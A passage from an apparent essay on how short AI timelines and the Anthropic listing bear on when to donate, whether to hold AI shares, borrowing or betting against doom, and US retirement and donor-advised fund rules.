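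Little of this can reach charities yet. Most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, until mid-May 2027, though the restriction could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, adds that many employees cannot give away most of their shares before the spring. The co-founders may have to wait a year for some of theirs.

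The co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. This is the largest of the three sums and the least certain. Canelakes notes that Anthropic's filing for the listing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have no legal duty to keep them, and have not decided how much they will give, when, or to whom.

The listing settles Dickens's doubt about whether there would be one, although a single event cannot show that 30% was an unreasonable estimate. We still don't know how much the shares will be worth when people can donate them. The $144 billion in the fund and the employee programme was worth $12 billion more on the first day of trading. In the comments on Kaufman's post, Yarrow Bouchard had put the chance of an AI bubble at about 95%, but added that Anthropic's founders and early employees would still have billions if the company's value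 fell to $100 billion, one-fifteenth of its value at listing. The fund and the employee programme would then hold roughly $9 billion, still several times what AI safety receives in a year.

Laing's doubt is also unresolved, and even employees who have moved shares into donor-advised funds may be slow to pass the money on. In Pollard's article, the historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but notes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The head of Daffy, which runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff and has an interest in people using them, says people working in AI are already giving.

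### Forecasts of the new giving

The most widely cited forecast is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. It adds the OpenAI Foundation's assets to the likely donations of Anthropic's founders and employees, for a total of about $370 billion, according to The Next Web. Donors would give $37 billion a year if they paid out 10% of this total annually.

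The payout rate matters as much as the size of the fortunes. In the Asterisk discussion of AI money, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich tended to give away only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $4–6 billion a year in donations. Reich called donor-advised funds a "scandal" because donors get the whole tax benefit at once and face no deadline for passing the money on. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted an average of 15–20% but said that some people empty their funds within a few years while others leave the money there for life.

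Reich also gave a reason why Ransohoff's estimate might be too low. Donors who expect AGI within ten years, and abundance after it, have little reason to save for later generations. If they act on that belief, they may give much faster than earlier philanthropists did.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's employees will support the same charities as Kaufman. The company itself has promised $50 million to Bay Area non-profits, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards. The American Treasury secretary said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children. These gifts are weak evidence of what the employees will choose, but they are a reason not to assume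 that most of the money will go to causes popular among effective altruists.

### The largest funder moved first

In December 2025, the month of Kaufman's post, Coefficient Giving planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommended programmes in 2026. Seven months later, before the listing, it raised this to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives much the same reasons as Kaufman. Coefficient Giving expects other donors to provide far more money in the coming years, so it wants to save more lives now, while doing so costs less, and to help charities grow before that money arrives. Shorter AI timelines were a secondary reason.

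This is evidence against Grilo's objection as it applied in 2025, because the largest funder had not yet adjusted to the coming money and the value of a dollar then fell. In 2025, a global health project had to save a year of healthy life for about $50 or less to get a grant from Coefficient Giving. In July 2026, the limit rose to $100. A donor who had passed up a project just inside the old limit would have needed to double her money to do as much good with one just inside the new limit. GiveWell's minimum fell from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, so money held back from its weakest acceptable grants would have had to grow by a third to do as much good.

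The same change strengthens Grilo's objection. If Coefficient Giving has forecast the new money correctly and moved enough of its spending forward, a dollar given to global health should do about as much good in 2027 as in 2026. An individual would then gain little from giving early. Coefficient Giving still thinks giving to GiveWell's programmes now is better than waiting a year, because GiveWell and the charities it funds need to build capacity for larger sums.

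GiveWell's figures also allow a rough estimate of how quickly returns diminish. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025, so the $1 billion expected this year would be about 2.4 times as much. If nothing else changed, that increase reduced the value of the last dollar by a quarter. This would happen if the good GiveWell does grew with roughly the 0.67 power of its spending, which means that returns would diminish more slowly than under a square root. In Manifund's trillion-dollar example, waiting would then be slightly better.

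That estimate could easily be wrong. GiveWell is hiring more researchers, who may find good projects it would otherwise have missed, which would make returns seem to diminish more slowly than they do. Its minimum may also fall further. Coefficient Giving calculates that its own new minimum is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. If GiveWell's minimum fell that far with the same $1 billion, the curve would be steeper than the square root, and giving now would be clearly better in Manifund's example. Coefficient Giving also thinks returns diminish faster in the rest of its global health work, which includes research and advocacy, than at GiveWell.

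Others expect good opportunities to last much longer. An article in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a series from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, claims that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, more than Ransohoff's $37 billion. If the claim is right, donors to global health have less reason to hurry than donors to a small field with few organisations.

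### Preparing for money that may not come

Early gifts may be especially useful if they help a charity handle larger sums later. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, and offers people without a phone one for about $15. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly found investment this year to build a supply chain for many more of these phones. Without them, it might not be able to distribute a sudden increase in donations right away.

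Coefficient Giving is trying to do the same on a larger scale. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it offered between $200,000 and more than $50 million to people who would start or expand funds devoted to a single problem. It prefers funds that could later use at least $100 million from other donors. It also argues that funders who can spend now should do so on behalf of those whose wealth is still tied up in shares.

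The bet could fail if less money arrives than expected. Coefficient Giving describes the future money as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that will soon go to philanthropy, and the portion of that share that will go to global health and wellbeing. If each number could be half or twice the best guess, the total could be anywhere from an eighth of the expected sum to eight times that sum. If little money arrives, charities that have hired staff in expectation of a boom would suffer most, while an individual who gave a year early would lose much less.

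A boom may also lower the quality of what donors can fund. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) recalls the months before FTX collapsed in 2022, when a lot of money was flowing into effective altruism. A Forum post from that April warned that people were learning to feign interest in the movement's causes to get grants. If this happens again, donors in 2027 or 2028 will have to work harder to separate good applicants from bad ones, and a dollar given then will be worth less than diminishing returns alone would suggest.

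### The engineer's next gift

The engineer could give next year's $12,000 to AI safety this December, or she could invest it until Anthropic's employees have had their first full year of selling and donating. How much she gains by giving early depends on how fast they give. Suppose AI safety would otherwise receive $1.85 billion a year, Manifund's total for 2026, and a fifth of the employees' $70 billion goes to the field over time. The last two columns show the total return she would need to make waiting as good as giving now:

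| Employees' yearly payout | New money for AI safety | Return needed, logarithmic | Return needed, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $0.2 billion | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | $1.4 billion | 76% | 33% |
| 20% | $2.8 billion | 151% | 59% |

An index fund would probably earn her about 7–11% over that time, so waiting could match giving now only in the top row. AI shares might earn more but would be riskier. The fifth is a guess, and the table leaves out the co-founders, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation, all of which could add to the new money. It also leaves out any response from large funders. If they have moved spending forward, as Coefficient Giving has in global health, they will have raised this year's total and may lower next year's, so she will need smaller returns.

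These figures apply only if she gives to the kind of work that Anthropic's employees are likely to support. Eric Neyman, another commenter on Kaufman's post, thought the argument was strongest for donors to ordinary tax-deductible charities, since employees have pledged much of their equity to them. Campaigns to pause AI may receive little of the money. The listing gives their supporters no added reason to give early, though they may have other reasons, such as the coming elections or their own short timelines.

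Donors also lose less by waiting if they can switch causes. Suppose the new donors fully fund the engineer's favourite research group next year, but she can still find a neglected political group that does 70% as much good per dollar as the research group does today. Her money would then have to grow by 43% to make up for the delay, however much the new donors gave to research.

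## Whether AI investments will outperform, and whether to hold them

An ordinary index fund would rarely earn enough to make waiting worthwhile, so donors who want to wait tend to look at AI shares. MacAskill and Davidson's hope of a 10- to 100-fold gain depends on markets not having priced in what AI will do. If investors already expect transformative AI, AI shares should do no better than other equally risky investments. In January 2023 the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates instead of share prices to check what investors expect.

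### What interest rates can show

The real interest rate is what a lender earns above inflation. Chow and his co-authors start from a standard formula for it:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is the economy's growth rate, σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending over time, and ρ is how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the assumed rate with aligned AI, gives 31%.

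Expecting extinction raises interest rates, much as expecting a boom does. People have little or no reason to save if they think they will soon be very rich or dead, and with fewer savers willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) likewise argues that beliefs about AI should affect even assets with no direct connection to it, such as American government bonds.

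A small example shows how uncertainty changes the real interest rate. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and ignore impatience. If everyone will be 20% richer in ten years, a dollar paid then is worth 83 cents today, which means a rate of 1.8% a year. If there is a 50% chance that AI makes everyone four times as rich instead, the dollar is worth 54 cents and the rate is 6.3%. If the 50% chance is of extinction instead, the rate is 9.1%. If everyone were certain to be four times as rich, the rate would be 14.9%. An uncertain boom raises the rate much less than a certain one because a dollar is worth more to people if the boom doesn't happen.

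Chow and his co-authors built a fuller version of this calculation. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. Without AI, their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. Different timelines would add to that rate as follows:

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
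| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years. Either investors were right, or the bond market was badly mispriced and someone could make a lot of money by trading against it.

They tested the link with growth by comparing the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the evidence is weaker than the number of points on their graphs suggests. Later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) found a similar link using inflation forecasts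 from 89 countries. It also found that real rates rise when forecasters become more optimistic about long-term growth. None of these data include growth close to 30%.

The evidence comes from studies of individuals, because no direct evidence was available on how people respond to the risk of extinction. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

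### Where rates stand in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since then. The 30-year real rate rose from a low of −0.44% in November 2021 to 2.72% on 11 June 2026, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*. In *The Scott Bessent Trade*, Kotok (2026) puts it at about 2.95% by 24 September and calls a 3% real yield on long-term government bonds a "generational rarity". Lange reports in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) that the ten-year real rate was also 2.95% on 3 December.

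The 30-year rate has therefore risen by about 1.35 points since the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole increase, the model implies roughly a 23% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The historical link between real rates and growth, extended to a real rate of 2.95%, implies American growth of about 4% a year over the next decade, which would be fast but far from explosive. If most investors shared the engineer's even odds of transformative AI within five years, the model would put the 30-year rate above 14%.

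AI probably did not cause the whole increase. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) lists several causes, including government deficits, expected rate rises and strong growth. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Their borrowing raises rates by increasing demand for capital, even if the lenders expect nothing unusual from AI.

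Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of 1.35 points is 0.27 points, which in the model corresponds to only about a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2043. ING considers inflation and deficits the main causes. However, Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that the rise in ten-year yields since February was mostly in real rates, so less of it can be due to expected inflation. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank also thinks investors may expect a productivity boom, according to Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026).

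Two market scares in the autumn cast doubt on the idea that AI is causing high yields. In early November, American voters backed limits on data centres and AI shares fell sharply. Stanciuc (2026) reported a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Long-term yields hardly moved. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) takes this as evidence that deficits are causing the high yields, because if AI were the cause, slower AI construction should have lowered them. One week is limited evidence, and something else may have held yields up.

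The other scare came on 15 October, when the ten-year yield fell to 5.10% despite two bad inflation reports (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Investors seem to have worried about an ordinary slowdown. If they had feared extinction, they would have had less reason to lend, and yields would have risen.

### Whether the bond market can be wrong

Someone who believes the AI Futures Project's forecasts has to explain why bond investors do not. Chow and his co-authors think the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect all public information, is a good starting assumption. One of their examples is the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954. The government kept secret that the bomb contained lithium, but lithium producers' shares rose 461% after the tests.

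A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that interest rates are different, because nobody can expect to get rich by betting on short timelines. The bet ties up an investor's money until she is dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. If she believes in short timelines, she should spend more now instead, and one person's spending has no visible effect on the bond market.

A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, wrote that nobody pays a financial analyst to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%, and that a fund manager who learned it was 10% would have to advise clients to withdraw their money and spend it. In the LessWrong discussion of *AGI and the EMH*, another commenter suggested that traders may ignore transformative AI because they have no way to profit from analysing it.

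Chow and his co-authors answer that an investor can profit as soon as other investors change their minds, without waiting for AI to arrive. If long-term rates rise by three percentage points, a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds could lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. By the same approximation, the rise since the end of 2022 would have reduced such a fund's value by about 27%, before counting interest. Paul Christiano has written publicly about making a bet of this kind. The bet fails if AI kills everyone before other investors notice anything.

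The objection is therefore stronger for extinction than for growth. Many investors would notice a boom that built up over several years, and those who moved first could enjoy their profits, but nobody could enjoy profits from betting on a sudden extinction. Low real interest rates are reasonable evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

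Even if people expect growth, interest rates might not rise as much as the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gave people more of what they already buy, a future dollar would be worth less to them. But AI might also create things nobody can buy today. Someone who expects an expensive cure for ageing in 2036 has a good reason to save for it, even if she expects to be much richer by then.

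People may also save more if they expect to lose their wages to AI while only a few owners benefit. Chow and his co-authors reply that rich people hold most of the assets, so their plans affect interest rates most, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit almost everyone. In Maresca's model, the race to save even pushes rates up.

### Why AI shares could still disappoint

Investors may be underestimating AI without shares being a bargain. A share's value depends on future dividends, and investors discount these more heavily when interest rates are high. If next year's dividend is $1, dividends grow at g and investors discount them at r, the share is worth

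1 / (r − g)

If a share will pay a $1 dividend next year and its dividends then grow as fast as the economy, it is worth $100 when growth is 2% and the real interest rate is 3%. It is also worth $100 when growth is 30% and the rate is 31%. If people care more about steady spending, so that σ is 2, the rates become 5% and 61%, and the same rise in growth cuts the share's value from about $33 to $3. An index fund might therefore gain nothing, or even crash, when investors realise that explosive growth is coming, and its owner would have to wait for the higher dividends.

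AI companies could do much better than the index if their profits grew faster than the economy. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that AGI will raise the value of companies that build it or supply what it needs, and lower the value of those it can replace. It is hard to tell the two apart in advance. Kaufman wrote in 2024 that markets were probably underreacting to AI, except in obvious cases such as the chipmaker Nvidia. He had not acted on this because he found it hard to pick winners and losers that prices did not already reflect.

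Some public AI shares have already produced the returns that proponents of waiting hope for. A commenter on Eth's post about lab equity calculated the return on a mix of Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC for an investor who borrowed as much as she put in, at 5.5% interest. She would have earned about 64% a year since January 2021, growing her money roughly tenfold. The commenter admitted choosing the companies with hindsight. Borrowing that much also doubles losses. When Nvidia fell 23% in one week in November 2026, an investor with the same share of debt who held only Nvidia would have lost 46% of her own money.

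The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% that week, its worst since 2020, Croucher reported in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive explains some of the fall in the company's shares. But investors sold even though Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Croucher also cites the European Central Bank's finding that most of the large American cloud companies now spend more cash than they bring in. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell another 7.36% as investors questioned whether AI sales could pay for all the data centres, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

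People who call AI a bubble often mean that the spending is too high for any likely profits. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) suggests that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify the spending. An investor with short timelines might find that increase plausible but could still lose money, because competition might pass most of the gains to customers, or a company might run out of cash a year before its technology paid off. Croucher points out that AI can succeed while many of the companies financing it struggle.

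The usual advice to people who fear a crash is to keep their investments. Mr. Money Mustache's *Will the AI Bubble Destroy our Retirement?* (2026) calculates that $100,000 invested in American shares twenty years ago would have grown to $852,000 today, despite the 2008 financial crisis. This is reassuring for a saver who can wait twenty years, but a donor who thinks her money must have its effect by 2031 may not have time to recover from a crash in 2028.

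### Mission hedging

A donor might want AI shares even if she expects them to do no better than an index fund. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed why a foundation that fights pollution might hold extra shares in polluting companies. When those companies prosper, there is more pollution to fight and the foundation has more money to fight it. Hauke Hillebrandt brought this strategy, called mission hedging, to the Effective Altruism Forum and extended it to other causes. Michael Dickens has tried to model how much of a portfolio to devote to it.

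For AI safety, the hedge helps only if money is more useful when AI is advancing fast. Suppose that AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. AI shares triple if it is fast and halve if it is slow, while an index fund grows by 75% either way, so the two investments have the same average return. If a dollar spent later does 0.9 units of good in the fast world and 0.3 in the slow one, the AI shares do 36% more good on average than the index fund. If those values are swapped, they do 36% less.

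Eth and his co-author think the opposite. AI shares will probably rise most if timelines are short, but a donor will then wish she had given sooner, and other donors who hold the same shares will also have more to give. If timelines are long, she will have more time to use the money, but the shares will probably have grown less.

Take two equally likely worlds, and let v include the chance that the donor can still give:

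| World | R | v | R × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives soon | 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| AI arrives later | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average | 10.75 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The donor does more good by giving the dollar now, because the true average is 0.65. Multiplying the averages is misleading, as it was in the first section's example, because it gives 3.3, which suggests waiting.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that a later dollar does 0.02 units of good in the first world. At 0.055, waiting and giving now would be equally good. At 0.2, which someone who shares MacAskill's hopes for cheap AI labour might find plausible, waiting would do almost two and a half times as much good. A mission hedger therefore needs the shares to rise while there is still time to sell them and fund something. She can use the gains if the shares rise two years before the important decisions, but she may be too late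 if they rise only once an AI company has pulled far ahead.

Even if she decides to give now, she still has to choose how to invest the money she cannot give yet. In the same example, an index fund that grew by 40% in both worlds would produce 0.43 units of good, less than the AI shares. But if a bubble burst in the slower world and the AI shares lost half their value, they would produce 0.35, less than the index fund. For money that has to wait, how far AI shares would fall if AI took longer than expected matters more than how high they might go.

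### Everyone holding the same shares

FTX's bankruptcy showed the risk of a movement depending on one company, as charities that had planned around Bankman-Fried's fortune had to find other donors. Eth and his co-author warn that most of the money for AI safety outside Dustin Moskovitz's fortune now appears to be in Anthropic and other AI companies. They think donors have good reasons to own a lot of AI shares, but suspect that the community owns too many.

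This gives a small donor a reason to hold something other than AI shares. Suppose AI safety receives $4 billion a year while AI shares do well and $1 billion a year after a crash. If the good the field does grows with the logarithm of its funding, an extra dollar does about four times as much good after the crash. A donor whose savings survived could then fund excellent projects that had just lost their other supporters. Other investments may therefore be a useful hedge for the community even if they look unexciting for an individual.

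Employees who rely on one AI company for both salary and savings face this problem more personally. Eth and his co-author suggest that these employees sell their lab equity and, if they still want to bet on AI, buy public AI shares such as Nvidia or Google. Employees can sell public shares on any trading day, whether to fund a good project or to cover their own needs. This advantage will shrink for Anthropic's employees as they become free to sell their company shares.

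Public shares also spread the risk across several companies, but not much beyond the industry. An Anthropic employee who had moved everything into Nvidia would have lost nearly a quarter of it in the week Anthropic listed. Cash and government bonds would protect her better. The engineer already owns some AI shares if her retirement account holds an ordinary American index fund, since large technology companies make up much of the index. Buying more would make her savings depend even more on one industry.

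### Whether buying AI shares does harm

Some donors refuse to hold shares in AI companies because they do not want to finance technology they fear. This was also one of Mowshowitz's objections to MacAskill's plan.

A common reply is that someone who buys Nvidia shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not Nvidia. If her purchase raises the price slightly, other investors will sell until it falls back. Her purchase probably still has some effect, since a higher share price helps a company raise money and attract staff, but that effect is likely to be tiny for a small investor. If she later donates a large profit to AI safety, the gift could easily outweigh the effect of her purchase.

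The reply is weaker when the money goes to the company. Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's listing paid Anthropic, and those who buy technology companies' new bonds pay for data centres directly. But $60,000 would have been less than a millionth of what Anthropic raised. A foundation that invested billions in a private funding round could not as easily argue that its money made little difference.

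Owning AI shares may also bias a donor's judgement, even if she is honest. A donor with most of her wealth in AI companies would lose money if governments paused AI development, so she might find reasons to oppose a pause or to delay giving. Mission hedging worsens this conflict of interest, because it works only if she is willing to sell when the danger is greatest, which may also be when the shares are rising fastest. She could reduce the temptation by deciding in advance when to sell, or by putting the shares in a donor-advised fund so that she cannot keep the profit.

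### Borrowing money to give now

Someone who expects money to become useless has a reason to borrow as well as to spend. In an extreme example from Chow and his co-authors, a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year can borrow $10 at no interest. Her expected repayment is only $5, because there may be nobody left to collect it. She should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. They call borrowing to donate "impatient philanthropy", the reverse of Trammell's idea. Unlike a bet on interest rates, borrowing works even if investors never notice the danger.

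Suppose the engineer has a 40% chance of being either dead or very rich in five years, in which case a debt would not matter to her. She borrows $10,000 at 8% and repays everything at the end. She would owe about $14,700, but there is only a 60% chance that the debt would matter, so its expected cost is about $8,800. On these odds, borrowing makes sense at any rate below about 10.8%.

Banks rarely offer such a loan to someone without property. With an ordinary five-year loan at 8%, she would start paying $203 a month immediately and would have paid back about $6,100 by the halfway point. So the loan would move her giving forward by much less than five years, and she would have to keep up the payments even if she lost her job. A mortgage lasts longer and usually costs less, but she could lose her home.

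These practical problems help explain why few people with short timelines seem to borrow. The result in the example is also an average. If the borrower is wrong about AI, she has to repay the whole debt, and she may also have little saved for retirement. Higher interest rates have made borrowing more expensive since 2022. Most donors can also bring some giving forward without a loan, by using savings or skipping a later gift.

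### Bets paid in advance

Someone who expects the world to end gains nothing from an ordinary bet on it, because she could not collect if she won. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects AI to kill everyone. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

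Vasco Grilo made a larger bet of this kind in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Grilo paid Colbourn €10,000, and Colbourn agreed to pay back about twice as much if AI has not killed everyone by the end of 2027.

Both bets are in effect loans that the borrower does not have to repay if the world ends. Yudkowsky's costs him about 5.5% a year above inflation if he loses, while Colbourn's costs roughly 22% a year. Someone who can get an ordinary loan at 8% would do better to take it than to accept Colbourn's terms, however likely she thinks doom is, unless she needs to use the full amount and make no payments until the bet ends.

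The sceptic also risks not being repaid, because the other person has every reason to spend or donate the money at once and may have nothing left in 2028. Grilo therefore has to trust Colbourn as well as be right about AI. A sceptic who didn't know the other person would probably ask for security, such as a house or shares, but someone who owned enough of either could usually sell some and donate the money without making a bet.

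## What people report doing, and the accounts they use

Most of the evidence about what people with short timelines do with their money comes from a few question threads on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. One Forum thread, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, drew nine answers in about 2022 and 2023. Several people reported more than one change:

| What changed | Answers, out of nine | Example |
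|---|---|---|
| Saving or spending | 4 | Left a workplace pension scheme |
| Work | 4 | Is moving into a career in AI |
| Health habits | 3 | Stopped buying longevity supplements |
| Giving | 2 | Now donates only to reduce existential risk |
| Having children | 1 | Put off a second child indefinitely |
| Where they live | 1 | Spends two-thirds of the time in San Francisco, away from family in Boston |

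Nobody said they were saving more, but only two people clearly saved less. One was the person who left the pension scheme. The other once aimed to save 70% of income and is now happy with 30–50%, which is still at least twice the usual 15%. A third still saves for retirement but spends more freely, and the fourth mentioned "medium-sized changes" without details. The two who changed their giving chose different recipients, but neither said they had given more or sooner.

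Six of the nine described sadness, low motivation or worse. One compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis and sought counselling. People who are upset about AI may be more likely to answer such a question, so the thread probably overstates how much the typical person with short timelines has changed.

Answers to a similar LessWrong question, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, varied more. One person saw no point in retirement planning because "we're all dead soon". Another had become more generous with donations and bought shares in AI companies. A third, who used to live very frugally to retire early, now spends more, partly because of short timelines and partly because they took time off during the pandemic and disliked not working.

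Others in that thread kept saving. One held a broad index fund in case AI turned out to be safe, governments paid little or no basic income, shares still earned returns and money was still useful. This person thought it unlikely that all four would happen together. A recently qualified doctor in India was preparing for a few years of mass unemployment. He thought his savings would probably last that long, and he hoped to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years because India might not be able to afford a basic income. He had dropped his plans to donate because billions of dollars already seemed to be going to AI safety and related work.

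A later Forum thread, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025), suggests that many people change nothing. It got three replies, and none mentioned a change in saving or giving. A university teacher carries on as before, though his parents own four houses in a Swedish forest that might be useful in an apocalypse. Another person thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years.

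Simon Newstead asked on the Forum whether short timelines might reduce giving. If this is a critical period, donations should be worth more than usual. But the same forecast makes people worry about their jobs and want to invest in AI while it is still growing, so they may hold on to their money. Newstead had only anecdotal evidence. The student who commented on Denkenberger's post has both motives, since he plans to buy AI shares in case he cannot find work. ScienceMon, the biologist, instead wanted to give more to global health "while I still can". These examples are too few to establish which reaction is more common.

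### What the surveys leave out

No published survey appears to compare how much people with short and long timelines save or give. The main survey of effective altruists, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, collected some of the data needed for this in 2020, when it asked what people had given in 2019. Rethink Priorities' *Donation* analyses that survey. David Moss, who works on the survey, wrote in a comment on Tremlett (2025), *Debate*, that it has not asked about donation amounts since then because space was short, the questions were sensitive, and other sources already had totals for the community.

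The 2020 results are a reason not to rely on how people describe themselves. Among those who said they were earning to give, the median person gave 4.58% of income, or $2,000, and only about 30% gave at least a tenth. Moss thought this was partly because many were new to the movement. Those who had joined between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of around 20% of income. A commenter suggested that some of the others might have been investing to give later, which looks the same as not giving when a survey asks only about donations.

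A 2024 survey of LessWrong users asked when they expected a technological singularity and how much they had given to charity in the past year. The median answers were 2040 and $300. The published results list the answers to each question separately, so they do not show whether people who expected an earlier singularity gave more. The survey did not ask about retirement savings.

### Retirement accounts for people who expect no retirement

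Nearly all the practical advice in these discussions assumes an American taxpayer, and some of it would mislead people elsewhere. British savers, for example, generally cannot withdraw from a private pension before they are 55, whereas Americans can often withdraw early by paying a penalty.

Jackson Wagner told the person who had left the workplace pension that a Roth account should be "strictly better" than an ordinary investment account, even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030. Savers put taxed income into a Roth account, as they would with ordinary savings, but owe no tax on the gains. Wagner added that they can take the money out at any time.

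That is true of what they paid in, but usually not of the gains. Suppose the engineer puts $7,500, the 2026 limit for someone her age, into a Roth IRA (an individual retirement account) and it grows to $10,500. She can withdraw the $7,500 without tax or penalty. If she also withdraws the $3,000 gain before she is 59½, she will usually owe income tax and a 10% penalty on it. At a 22% income tax rate, that comes to $960. In an ordinary account she would owe about $450 in capital gains tax. The Roth account is better if she can leave the gains in the account, but worse if she needs everything within a few years.

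Wagner also wrote that first-time home buyers can withdraw from traditional retirement accounts without the penalty. Someone corrected this claim. The exception applies to IRAs but not 401(k)s, and it covers only $10,000, so it saves a buyer at most $1,000.

A traditional 401(k) can be a surprisingly good place to keep runway. The engineer pays no income tax on what she puts in, but owes it when she takes the money out. She could put in $10,000 of salary, or take it as pay and keep $7,800 after tax at 22%. The table shows what she would have if she withdrew the money early, ignoring investment growth and state taxes:

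| Her situation when she withdraws | 401(k) | Ordinary savings |
|---|---|---|
| Lost her job, no other income that year | $9,000 | $7,800 |
| Moved to a new job with the same pay | $6,800 | $7,800 |
| Same, but her old employer had added 50% | $10,200 | $7,800 |

In the first case she pays the 10% penalty but no income tax, because her income that year is below the amount every taxpayer can earn tax-free. The account therefore does best when she most needs the money. However, many employers restrict withdrawals by current employees, which is a serious drawback for someone who wants to give soon.

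Denkenberger makes an exception to his rule when an employer matches contributions generously, and the last row supports it. With a 50% match, she comes out well ahead even if she withdraws early and pays both the tax and the penalty, provided she stays long enough for the employer's contribution to become hers. Someone who leaves such a scheme because of short timelines may give up money they could have spent or donated within a few years.

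Kaufman thinks that contributing the maximum to a retirement account often makes sense even for people who don't expect a normal retirement, because it protects their savings. For example, creditors in the US generally cannot take money in a 401(k).

### Donor-advised funds and tax deductions

American tax rules reward people for giving several years' donations at once, whatever their timelines. In 2026 a single taxpayer can deduct $16,100 without listing any expenses, so she gains from listing her donations only if they and her other deductible expenses exceed that amount. If the engineer has no other such expenses, her usual $12,000 gift saves her only about $220 in tax, through a new $1,000 deduction for people who do not list expenses.

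If she gave two years' donations this December and nothing next year, she would save about $1,600 in tax instead of $440. If she gave five years' donations, or $60,000, she would save about $9,500 instead of $1,100. The deduction makes front-loading cheaper, but she would still have less in savings to live on.

A donor who puts money into a donor-advised fund can claim the deduction now, before choosing the charities, which suits someone who has had an unusually good year. The donor also pays no tax on the fund's investment gains.

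The fund's main disadvantage is that it can support only tax-deductible charities, which may do limited lobbying and cannot back candidates. Eth and his co-author therefore advised lab shareholders not to use one unless they were confident they would support only such charities. They thought some political and lobbying groups did far more good per dollar, even after allowing for the lost deduction. At a tax rate of 22%, a fully deductible $1 gift costs the donor 78 cents, so a non-deductible gift has to do about 28% more good per dollar to be the better choice. At 35%, it has to do about 54% more.

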